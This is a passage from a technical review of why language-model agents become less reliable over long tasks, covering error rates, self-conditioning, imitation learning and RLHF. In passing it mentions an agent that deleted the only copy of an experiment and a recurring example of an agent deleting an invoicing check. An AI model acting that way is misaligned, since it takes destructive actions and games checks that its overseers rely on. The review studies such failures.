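for tasks that share a Weibull shape and differ only in difficulty. A constant hazard means that the single-run curve reaches the two-run success rate at exactly twice the task length. If the hazard rises during the task, the single-run curve gets there sooner, at 1.41 times the length for $k=2$.

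Zhao applied this to METR's run-level data. Clear evidence of a falling hazard would require a 95% interval for $1/k$ entirely above one, and no model had one. For the five frontier models in METR's older data release, the intervals from runs in separate batches all lay below one, which points to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

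The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The data aren't enough to verify either assumption. The time a task takes humans may also be only a loose measure of its difficulty, which would produce the same pattern even if agents' reliability didn't change during the task. The horizon data are therefore only weak evidence that agents become less reliable as a task goes on, and they give no good reason to think agents become more reliable. A better test would use the same task at several lengths.

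*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) comes closer to this. Mittal collected 10,664 traces from nine models on four synthetic tasks for which a program can compute the correct answer, such as keeping several account balances or applying a series of edits to a short string. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are old by 2026 standards. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric decline fitted the data better than a straight line or a sudden threshold.

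That isn't strong evidence for a constant error rate, because the best of three curves can still be wrong. In the most agent-like task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one node at a time. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with 4 links, 67% of the time with 8 and 27% with 16. A constant rate that gives 67% at 8 links would give 82% at 4 and 45% at 16. Qwen2.5-72B dropped even more abruptly, from 87% at 8 links to 13% at 16, where a constant rate would give 76%. The reported rates are all close to multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts per model at each length, but noise from a sample that small is unlikely to explain such a drop.

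Mittal also reports that average accuracy per step in long traces fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. He describes this as a rising hazard, which fits poorly with his claim that success depends on a single reliability figure. It isn't clear how much of the fall comes from new mistakes, because a wrong balance carried forward can make later answers wrong even if the model calculates correctly from then on.

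### Mistakes that come in clusters

The constant-rate model also assumes that a mistake is equally likely after a correct step and after a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Variation between traces can produce nearly the same numbers even when no mistake causes another. Suppose 95% of traces have an error rate of 2% per step, the other 5% have an error rate of 60% because the task is too hard for the agent, and steps within each trace are independent. In the pooled data, the error rate is 3.2% after a correct step and 38% after a wrong one, because most of the wrong steps come from the traces where the task is too hard. Zhao identified the same problem in the horizon curves.

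Some of the mistakes probably cluster because earlier ones cause later ones. An agent that has edited the wrong file will often build on that edit. When Rahman and colleagues had language models classify the mistakes, the share that were new, rather than consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a trace to 39% in the last third. But mistakes can accumulate this way without the model becoming more error-prone. If the invoicing agent's later changes all depend on a bad edit, they can all fail without any further lapse in coherence.

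Clustering on its own also makes error-free runs of long tasks more common, because the same number of mistakes falls in fewer traces. The software-engineering rates correspond to an overall error rate of about 4.8% per step. If errors at that rate were independent, about 9% of 50-step traces would contain none. If they cluster as the two rates describe, about 21% would contain none.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares success on tasks of different lengths with a geometric prediction. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have solved about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it solved 22.2%. Correlated errors, the study's suggested explanation, can't account for this gap alone, since they would push success above 33%. Either the model became more error-prone later in the task or the long tasks were harder at each step. Average success across the study's ten models barely changed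 between long tasks (50.5%) and very long ones (52.1%), so the task sets probably differed in difficulty.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues call the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". As evidence, they cite Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop of confused behavior and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to when the context filled up. Chen and colleagues also cite the coherence collapse observed by Kim and colleagues, in which failures concentrate after an agent has reached the right code.

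The survey overstates the strength of a third piece of its evidence. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for traces in which a coding agent states a conflict in its reasoning and then acts without resolving it. In one, the agent noted that its result violated a rule that a variable has no causes, and simply reversed the arrows that broke the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged this pattern in 16 of 44 traces from a Qwen model. Fifteen of the 16 failed, compared with 13 of the other 28.

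Pandya and colleagues claim only that the conflict flags predict failure. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the chance of an error depends on what happened earlier in the task. But hard tasks lead to both more conflicts and more failures, which could explain the association without any such dependence. A simple count of words such as "however" and "wait" separated failures about as well as the flags did. On a second model, the gap was 20 points and not statistically significant. The first flag also came late in the failed traces, at a median of 84% of the way through, and nobody checked the flags against human labels.

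### Context length and self-conditioning

Testing whether earlier mistakes make a model perform worse requires changing the mistakes while keeping everything else the same. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that allows this. The model gets a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model only has to carry out a plan, since the words it receives set the plan and the dictionary contains all the knowledge it needs.

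The main experiment tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion. Each model worked through 100 sequences and answered without writing out its reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models lasted much longer, and Qwen3-32B had the longest horizon, at no more than 15 turns.

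The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs when they did only one of the two. When Sinha and colleagues gave them the numbers directly and asked only for the running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when the models had to look up a number and update the total in the same turn.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the sequences went on. The growing context might make the model less reliable whatever it contains, or the model might be reacting to its own mistakes in that context, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate these explanations, they replaced the model's past answers with histories containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at a fixed later turn, such as turn 100.

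Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which isolates the effect of a longer context. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The context was just as long and the next addition was no harder, so the errors themselves must have caused the additional drop. A wrong total in the history doesn't automatically make the next turn wrong, because turn accuracy measures only whether the latest update is correct. This is much stronger evidence than clusters of errors in ordinary traces, where the model's mistakes and the state of the task change together.

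The two effects responded differently to model size. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but their accuracy still fell as errors were added to it. A hundred turns of single numbers is a short text compared with the whole files and pages of test output an agent reads, so the high accuracy on clean histories doesn't show that large models handle long contexts well in general.

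Mittal instead shortened the history while keeping the number of operations the same. Success declined faster as tasks got longer, which he takes as evidence that the number of steps matters rather than the length of the context. But shortening the history also removed information that the models had generated and might have needed. On the running-sum task, which requires only the latest total, removing old turns helped. Rewriting a history at constant length is a cleaner test than cutting it, since cutting changes both the amount of text and the information available to the model.

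Sinha and colleagues point to pretraining as the reason a model copies its own mistakes, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, so it isn't simply a defect. On this account, self-conditioning can occur in a model that was never trained on human feedback.

However, the experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from RLHF. It tested finished models and didn't compare them with their versions from before preference training, so it can't show whether that training strengthens or weakens their tendency to go along with the context.

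The Qwen3 models did not self-condition when thinking was enabled, which makes them write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to focus on completing the task rather than continuing the text. Or the models may have worked on each turn more independently because the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

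Qwen3 uses the same weights with thinking on or off, and it self-conditioned with thinking off. Reinforcement learning therefore can't have removed the tendency in both modes, although it may have removed it in thinking mode only. Gemma 3 also still self-conditioned when prompted to reason step by step with its past reasoning left in the context. This again fits the second explanation, but the models differ in too many other ways to settle the question. A direct test would repeat the experiment with a thinking model's old reasoning kept in its context.

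Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers per turn. GPT-5, the best thinking model of the time, could add 2,176 at the study's 80% standard.

Outside the running-sum task, the evidence for self-conditioning is much weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotations of failed traces from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the attempt failed. They judged that roughly 48% of failures followed this pattern in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant).

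The researchers based these percentages on their own interpretation of failure descriptions, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell which steps are correct in such tasks. An agent that keeps rewording the same failed product search may be copying its past behavior, or it may be unable to come up with a better approach. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by altering the agent's history, which is difficult in realistic tasks because they would also have to change the files and web pages to match.

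### Learning from someone else's traces

Supervised fine-tuning adds a different problem. It often trains an agent on traces from an expert, either a person or a stronger model. The expert seldom makes mistakes, so the traces contain few examples of how to recover from them. If the agent makes a mistake, it faces a situation that its training hardly covered. This is another form of covariate shift, and it can occur even if the agent has no tendency to imitate its past errors.

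Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage it can do. Let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance, averaged over steps, that the learner acts differently from the expert in situations the expert would reach. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon.$$

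One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake, since the probability that it ever departs from the expert's path is at most $T\epsilon$. The other comes from the learner possibly doing badly at every remaining step once it is off the path, for a total loss of up to $T$.

For a 50-step task with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the additional cost can reach $50^2 \times 0.01 = 25$. A learner reaches this limit if it takes a wrong first step in half of its attempts and never recovers. Its average error rate is only $0.5/50$, or 1%, but it loses all 50 steps in half of its attempts. If the errors are spread evenly over the task, the limit is about half as large, but it still grows with the square of $T$.

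Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) reduced this penalty with DAgger, a procedure in which the expert provides the correct action for situations the learner itself has reached. Apart from terms that shrink with further rounds of training, the additional cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately. With $u=1$, the limit in the example falls from 25 to 0.5.

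The improvement depends on mistakes being repairable. If the expert could restore the invoicing check in one step, $u$ would be small. In one of the traces that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. No expert could undo that, so $u$ could be as large as $T$, and the limit would again grow quadratically with $T$. The two limits also use different error rates. DAgger's $\epsilon$ is measured in the situations the learner itself reaches, where the right action may be harder to learn, so the true gain can be smaller than the comparison of 25 with 0.5 suggests.

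The quadratic figure is also misleading for many agents because their tasks are scored only as a pass or a fail, so a run can lose at most one point rather than one point per step. The additional chance of failure is then at most $T\epsilon$, or 0.5 in the example. This is close to the 39% failure rate that the constant-rate model predicts for an agent with 99% accuracy per step on 50-step tasks.

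Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, went further and showed when plain imitation avoids the quadratic penalty even if costs add up at every step. They studied learners trained with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that supervised fine-tuning uses on each token. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in a given situation, and the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's. After $n$ expert traces, the loss in expected reward is of order

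$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. The number of steps doesn't appear separately. With a reward at every step, $R$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the penalty is linear. With a single point for passing, it need not grow with $T$ at all.

This is compatible with the 2010 result because Foster and colleagues start from the number of traces instead of an error rate per step. The learner that goes wrong on its first step half the time assigns a probability of one half to the expert's choice. Over 100 traces, the expert's policy would make the data $2^{100}$ times more likely, so training that finds the best-fitting policy would not produce such a learner. The worst case in the older bound remains possible only when there is too little data to rule it out.

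The result requires that $\log|\Pi|$ not grow with the length of the task. This is plausible for a language model, which uses the same weights at every step, but would fail for a learner that needed separate parameters for each step. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the loss shrinks more slowly as traces are added. Foster and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the policies, a learner can't in general improve on this guarantee by asking the expert for advice during its own runs.

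The condition that the learner can represent the expert is the hardest for an agent to satisfy. A small model trained on a stronger model's traces may be unable to reproduce its decisions, and a human expert may act on knowledge that never appears in the trace. In those cases the agent will keep departing from what the expert would do, no matter how many traces it trains on, so it will need to know what to do after a mistake such as deleting a check.

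## What training on human preferences adds to the problem

Accumulated errors, self-conditioning and training on someone else's traces can all make an agent lose coherence without any human feedback, so only the additional loss should be attributed to RLHF. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) make a typical argument that RLHF contributes to the problem. They write that policies trained with it are prone to exposure bias, a weakness in contexts unlike those in training, and that this leads to unsafe or incoherent responses, particularly on long tasks. They base this on earlier publications. Their own experiments concern safety rules, for instance in a text navigation game, and don't test coherence.

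The harm has four main possible causes: training only on the last reply, small shifts that add up over a long trace, raters who reward early answers, and a narrower range of outputs.

### Training only the last reply

When developers apply a single-turn method to stored conversations of $H$ turns, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_H\sim D,\; y_H\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_H)}\big[r(s_H,y_H)\big]$$

minus the usual KL penalty. Here $s_H$ is a history from the stored dataset $D$, up to the user's last message, and $y_H$ is the policy's final reply. In the invoicing task, training would take the first 43 turns from someone else's trace and score only the closing report. Nothing the agent learned from this would bear directly on whether to delete the check at step 40.

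Gao and colleagues tested how much this matters. They started from a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters and had a larger Llama model play the user for five turns. One learned reward model supplied the scores for every run. They trained with three algorithms (DPO and two others, RLOO and REBEL), and GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the starting model on 500 conversations. Averaging their results over the three algorithms gives these win rates against the starting model:

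| Earlier turns in training | Replies compared in training | Turns trained | Win rate at turn 1 | Win rate at turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Stored | Last only | 50.4% | 46.1% |
| Stored | Newly sampled | Last only | 54.9% | 46.6% |
| Stored | Newly sampled | Any | 57.3% | 50.5% |
| The model's own | Newly sampled | Last only | 52.7% | 52.1% |

A win rate below 50% means that GPT-4 preferred the model as it was before training. All six runs that trained the last reply on stored histories were below 50% at turn 5. This is some of the best evidence that preference training can make replies worse late in a conversation, but it isn't overwhelming. Only two of the six runs (42.2% and 42.6%) were below 50% by more than the margin of error, which is about four points with 500 conversations.

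Win rates fell by four to eight points over the conversation when the earlier turns were stored, even if training covered every turn. They fell by less than one point when the model had produced the earlier turns itself, so the decline seems to come mainly from covariate shift. Training on all turns also raised the win rate at both the start and the end. The averages hide some variation, since the RLOO run on the model's own histories was also below 50% at turn 5.

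GPT-4's preferences are only a rough measure of coherence, and five turns is a short conversation. The starting model had also already been tuned for chat, so the experiment measures the effect of additional preference training. Even so, it shows that the usual training method can improve a model's first reply while making its fifth worse.

A unit test that scored only the last turn of stored traces would create the same mismatch, so the problem doesn't depend on human preferences. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn methods, describes single-turn optimisation as typical of early RLHF and reports that researchers have since extended preference training to whole conversations. Gao and colleagues' remedy, REFUEL, trains on conversations that the current policy has just produced.

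### Small shifts over many tokens

The KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference model over one reply, but even a tiny shift per token can become large over a long trace. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum over texts the policy writes gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

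$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y_{1:n})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{1:n})\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. That text includes tool output, but tool output adds no terms because a tool returns the same result to both models after the same history. So $n$ counts only the tokens the agent writes.

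If the average shift is 0.001 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) per token, a 500-token reply has a divergence of 0.5 nats, and an agent's 50,000-token output has a divergence of 50 nats. The policy then typically assigns the reply about 1.6 times the probability that the reference model does, and the longer output about $5\times10^{21}$ times.

The guarantee weakens as the output gets longer. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is $D$ nats, the probability of any outcome, such as a crash on empty orders, can differ between the two models by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. At 0.001 nats per token, that limit is about 2 percentage points for one token, 50 for 500 tokens, and 100 for 2,000, where the inequality no longer rules anything out.

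Training on single replies does little to discourage this. At Roitman's example value of $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty on the 500-token reply is only 0.025. If training applied the same $\beta$ to the whole trace, the penalty would be 2.5, too large for a reward between 0 and 1 to offset.

But a large divergence doesn't have to affect coherence. A policy that starts each turn with "Sure" where the reference model would write "OK" can accumulate many nats without changing a single action. A harmful change can also be small. Suppose the reference model deletes the invoicing check in 1% of traces, the trained policy deletes it in 50%, and they otherwise behave identically. The divergence is

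$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 1.6 \text{ nats},$$

or about 3% of the 50 nats in the earlier example.

Measured divergences also predict quality poorly. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues fixed the user's questions in advance. Two REBEL runs on reasoning conversations ended with KL divergences from the reference model of 61 and 63, but their win rates were 34% and 73%. A third run had a divergence of 122 and a win rate of 70%. The source conversations had at most 2,048 tokens. If the generated ones were about as long and these figures are totals in nats, the shift was at least 0.03 nats per token, about 30 times the figure in the example.

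The chain rule holds for any training method, including SFT and training on unit tests. It explains how a change too small to notice in a chat could matter over a long trace, but it gives no reason to expect the change to be for the worse.

### Raters and early answers

Raters who compare single replies don't see what happens next. Suppose a user asks for a faster report and might mean either of two reports. An assistant that guesses will be right half the time, and the user will correct half of the wrong guesses, so 75% of these conversations succeed. Asking which report the user means would raise that to 95%. A rater who sees only the first reply may still prefer the guess, because it contains finished work.

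Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well models perform when a user reveals a task gradually. They took 600 instructions from six kinds of task: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. They split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and that some melt.

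The experiment covered 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ran each instruction ten times in each condition. When the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their average score was 39% lower, in relative terms, than when they received it all at once. When they received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their full-instruction score, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

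Most of the decline came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of one instruction, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but good and bad runs of the same instruction now differed by about 50 points. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, turning off the randomness in both the assistant's and the user's sampling still left a gap of about 30 points.

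When Laban and Hayashi looked for causes, they found that models proposed complete solutions too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on those first attempts. In one variant, the user restated every requirement in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, compared with 90.9 when it received the same requirements with no conversation before them. It had all the requirements in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have caused the 14-point drop.

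This resembles self-conditioning, but thinking removed self-conditioning for Qwen3 in the running-sum task, whereas here the thinking models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the others. The thinking models' replies were also about a third longer, which gave them more chances to make assumptions.

Early answers are consistent with raters rewarding replies that look complete. However, Laban and Hayashi tested 15 finished models and didn't compare any of them with its base or SFT version. The models could also have learned to answer early from SFT examples in which every question gets an immediate full answer.

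Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants. For example, a model may take a user's next fragment as approval of its earlier guess when the user meant it as a correction. They reran four of the tasks and revealed the details in a logical order, whereas the original study had shuffled them. GPT-5.2's reported average still fell from 92.7% in the single-turn version to 48.5% in the multi-turn version, although its four single-turn scores average 91.1%.

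They then added a mediator, a model that rewrites the conversation as one explicit request before the assistant sees it. The mediator follows rules drawn from pairs of failed conversations and successful single-turn instructions. It raised scores by 20 to 24 points for the three models they tested. With GPT-4o-mini, summarizing the conversation raised the score by only about one point and a memory system by three, which suggests forgetting wasn't the main problem.

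Liu and colleagues also suggest that RLHF contributes to the problem. They call guessing early a rational strategy for a model trained to be helpful by a process that often penalises evasive replies. This is plausible, but they didn't test it either, because they too studied only finished models.

Their results don't establish their further claim that better training alone cannot close the gap. They argue that the user's messages leave out information about what the user wants, and that no model can recover it. But by the end of these conversations the user has revealed every detail, and the mediator makes up more than half of the loss using the same messages. If one model can learn to rewrite the conversation, developers could probably train the assistant to interpret it correctly. Information is missing only in the early turns, when the best reply may be a question. Scoring that reply alone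 gives the model little credit for the better answer that the question makes possible.

It isn't clear how far this applies to agents. Laban and Hayashi found no comparable decline when two models translated a document a few sentences at a time, because each part could be translated independently. The invoicing agent received both of its requests at the start. A closer parallel would be an agent that commits to a fix before reading the test output, then keeps patching that fix as the output shows it to be wrong.

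### A narrower range of outputs

Preference training also makes a model's outputs more alike. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Llama 2 and OLMo, which are now old models, and in preference-trained versions such as Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2. It first measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts existing text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of $-\ln p$ per token, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

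The preference-trained models had higher perplexity than their base models on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news, and even chat data similar to what developers use for RLHF. Training both kinds of model further on each collection didn't generally close the gap.

On their own text, the same models gave the most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. But on text written by people, the preference-trained models spread probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

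Li and colleagues also sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of a preference-trained model's replies to a prompt. Many replies shared what they call anchor spans, passages of at least 30 characters that recur at the same place in at least a fifth of the replies. The text between these passages varied from reply to reply. In their examples, the base model's replies had no such structure, even with sampling settings that gave the two models similar variety overall.

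This could hurt an agent that is stuck. Suppose it picks the same wrong fix with probability 0.9 on each attempt, even after that fix has failed. The chance that it tries anything else within three attempts is $1-0.9^3$, or 27%. If the probability were 0.6, the chance would be 78%.

Li and colleagues argue the opposite, that narrowing helps long text stay coherent. They reason that a model can follow a plan only if it can predict what it will do later, and one odd token can lead a base model away from its plan. With the same numbers, an agent that has to choose the same approach at each of ten separate steps succeeds in 35% of traces if it chooses that approach with probability 0.9 each time, but in only 0.6% if the probability is 0.6. Whether narrowing helps or hurts an agent depends on whether its plan is good.

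Their evidence for the benefit is indirect. They trained linear predictors on the internal states of Llama 2 7B and its preference-trained version. The predictors forecast upcoming tokens more accurately for the preference-trained version, which may mean that the model plans ahead, or only that its text is easier to predict. They didn't score the coherence of the replies or test long tasks. An agent also reads a lot of tool output, and a model's confidence in its own writing may not help it with text it didn't write.

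Narrowing also affects measurement, because error-incoherence tends to fall when repeated runs become more alike.

It isn't certain that reinforcement learning causes the narrowing. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 showed a similar loss of variety, such as a tendency to give 97 when asked for a random number. OpenAI had trained it without reinforcement learning, to imitate samples that people rated highly. People had blamed RLHF before this was known. The evidence is informal, since it comes from users' prompts and OpenAI published few details of the training. People had still chosen the samples, so human preferences could be a cause even if reinforcement learning isn't. Heavy fine-tuning of any kind may also have the same effect. Li and colleagues can't rule this out, because they compared the base model with the final one and skipped the SFT stage between them.

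### The same model before and after preference training

Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, come closer to isolating the preference stage. They compared the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with versions that had also gone through DPO. Each test conversation had up to eight user messages, and the last was an instruction that also made sense alone. GPT-4.1 compared the model's reply with the reply that an older GPT-4 model had given to the same instruction without any conversation. In a further test, it compared the model's reply with the model's own single-turn reply. All the figures are win rates in percent, except for the gap, which is in points:

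| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Single turn | Multi-turn | Gap | Multi-turn against its own single-turn reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.9 | 10.0 | −13.9 | 30.1 |
| DPO on single turns | 42.8 | 37.4 | −5.4 | 35.0 |
| The same, plus 10,000 conversations cut to one turn | 50.1 | 38.6 | −11.5 | 38.9 |
| The same, plus those 10,000 conversations in full | 44.9 | 38.7 | −6.2 | 40.9 |
| The same, plus 20,000 full conversations | 44.7 | 43.4 | −1.3 | 44.2 |

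After preference training on single replies, the multi-turn score rose from 10.0 to 37.4, a bigger gain than in single turns, which suggests that the training didn't damage later turns. The model still did worse in multi-turn conversations, where its replies lost to its own single-turn replies about 65% of the time. Training on the additional 10,000 conversations cut to one turn widened the gap, but only because it raised the single-turn score while the multi-turn score barely changed.

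This fits the claim that single-turn training fails to teach a skill better than the stronger claim that it destroys one. The last rows give less clear evidence about the remedy. Using the 10,000 conversations in full produced almost the same multi-turn score as shortening them, and only the larger set made a visible difference. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run. For the additional conversations, a stronger model wrote the preferred replies and a weaker one wrote the rejected replies, so this part of the study didn't use human ratings.

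The result seems to conflict with the below-50% win rates that Gao and colleagues found at turn 5, but the two tests differ in who wrote the earlier turns. In Graf and colleagues' main test, the older GPT-4 model wrote them, so the Olmo model's own mistakes could not build up. In Gao and colleagues' test, each model continued its own conversation, as an agent does. Their test is therefore closer to an agent's situation, even though it started from a model already tuned for chat.

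Two other comparisons found little sign of damage. *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) compares SFT with SFT followed by DPO in three small models that hold both practical and casual conversations. DPO raised the models' win rates by 9 to 18 points and changed two measures of accuracy over whole dialogues by at most 1.1 points. Five of the six accuracy changes were decreases, which is consistent with a small loss of accuracy or none.

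*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) compares SFT with reinforcement learning for very long pieces of writing, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a writing benchmark, the reinforcement learning version scored 1,221 and the SFT version 964. With further pretraining first, the scores were 1,447 and 971. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to make long outputs worse. But a long essay is a single reply, with no tool results partway through, and a writing score doesn't directly measure consistency.

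The strongest argument against RLHF concerns its training data. Scoring the last reply in conversations the model didn't write can make its later turns worse, though an automatic reward could have the same effect. The argument against human preferences themselves is much weaker. Raters may well encourage early answers, but neither study of gradually revealed tasks tested whether they do. RLHF also narrows a model's outputs, which could help an agent as easily as hurt it.

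None of these studies tests the base, SFT and preference-trained versions of one model on the same long agent task. Open recipes make that experiment feasible because they provide the intermediate versions. It should train four copies of one SFT model for the same number of updates. One copy gets more SFT, to control for the extra training. Two train on human ratings of single replies, one with stored histories and the other with histories it has just produced. The fourth trains on human ratings of whole traces.

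All four would then attempt coding tasks of several lengths in a fixed harness, with hidden checks after every turn. They would also do the running-sum task with errors inserted into the history, to show whether preference training strengthens self-conditioning. The base model could also do the running-sum task if its prompt included a few worked examples, but it would probably fail the coding tasks because of formatting alone.

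| Explanation | Expected result on long tasks |
|---|---|
| Rewarding preferred replies damages coherence | Both single-reply copies do worse than the copy with more SFT |
| Stored histories do the damage | Only the copy trained on stored histories does worse |
| Single-reply training leaves coherence untaught | Both single-reply copies match the copy with more SFT, and the whole-trace copy does better |
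| Narrowing helps the agent keep to a plan | Both single-reply copies do better than the copy with more SFT |

More than one explanation could be true, so two further checks would help. Testing the copies at intervals during training would show whether any damage grows with more preference training. If the single-reply copies do better, the experimenter could raise the randomness of their sampling until their outputs are as varied as those of the copy with more SFT. If the advantage then disappears, it probably came from the narrowing of their outputs.

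## Training the agent on situations it creates itself

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, win rates held up over the conversation only when the model had written the earlier turns itself. This suggests letting an agent run, mistakes included, and training it on the situations it reaches. It is hard to work out what the agent should have done in those situations, because they are new and don't come with an expert's next action as stored traces do.

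### An expert labels every turn

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, asks the expert for the missing action. After each attempt, it adds the expert's answers to the training data and retrains the learner on the larger dataset before the next attempt. In the invoicing task, the expert would read the first 39 turns and answer that the agent should leave the check alone at step 40. If the agent deleted the check anyway, the expert would answer that it should restore it at step 41, an answer that ordinary SFT data would hardly ever contain.

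Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, adapted the procedure to coding agents. At each turn, the teacher acts with probability $\beta$ and the student acts otherwise. The teacher also writes an action at every turn, whichever model acts, and only the teacher's actions serve as training targets. The student minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{mixed traces},\;\tilde a\sim\pi_e(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s)\big]$$

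where $s$ is the history so far, $\pi_e$ the teacher, $\tilde a$ the teacher's action and $\pi_\theta$ the student. This is the ordinary SFT loss, except that the student wrote some of the turns in $s$. The method uses no human preferences and no reward.

The student and teacher alternate because a weak student acting alone often goes wrong within a few turns. Most of the teacher's labels would then be for attempts that could no longer succeed.

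The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialised for code. They worked on SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with unit tests. The main test used the 466 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that would build on the team's system:

| Training | Solved, 4B student | Solved, 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
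| GRPO with unit tests as the reward | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful traces | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation (the teacher grades the student's own tokens) | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, alternating by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation is 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger, or about 18 and 17 tasks. For independent runs, the standard error of such a difference is nearly three points, so neither lead is convincing alone, though DAgger is ahead with both students. Its 6.4-point lead over SFT for the 8B student is more convincing. The GRPO result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, since those runs used only 293 training tasks.

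SFT also had less data, because it used only the 684 teacher traces that passed their tests, while DAgger kept any trace that ended in a valid patch submission and could use up to 2,560. But the extra data probably doesn't explain the whole gain. When the team matched the number of training samples, the 4B student trained with SFT peaked at 20% on a 100-task subset and then slipped to 19%, while the one trained with DAgger reached 26%.

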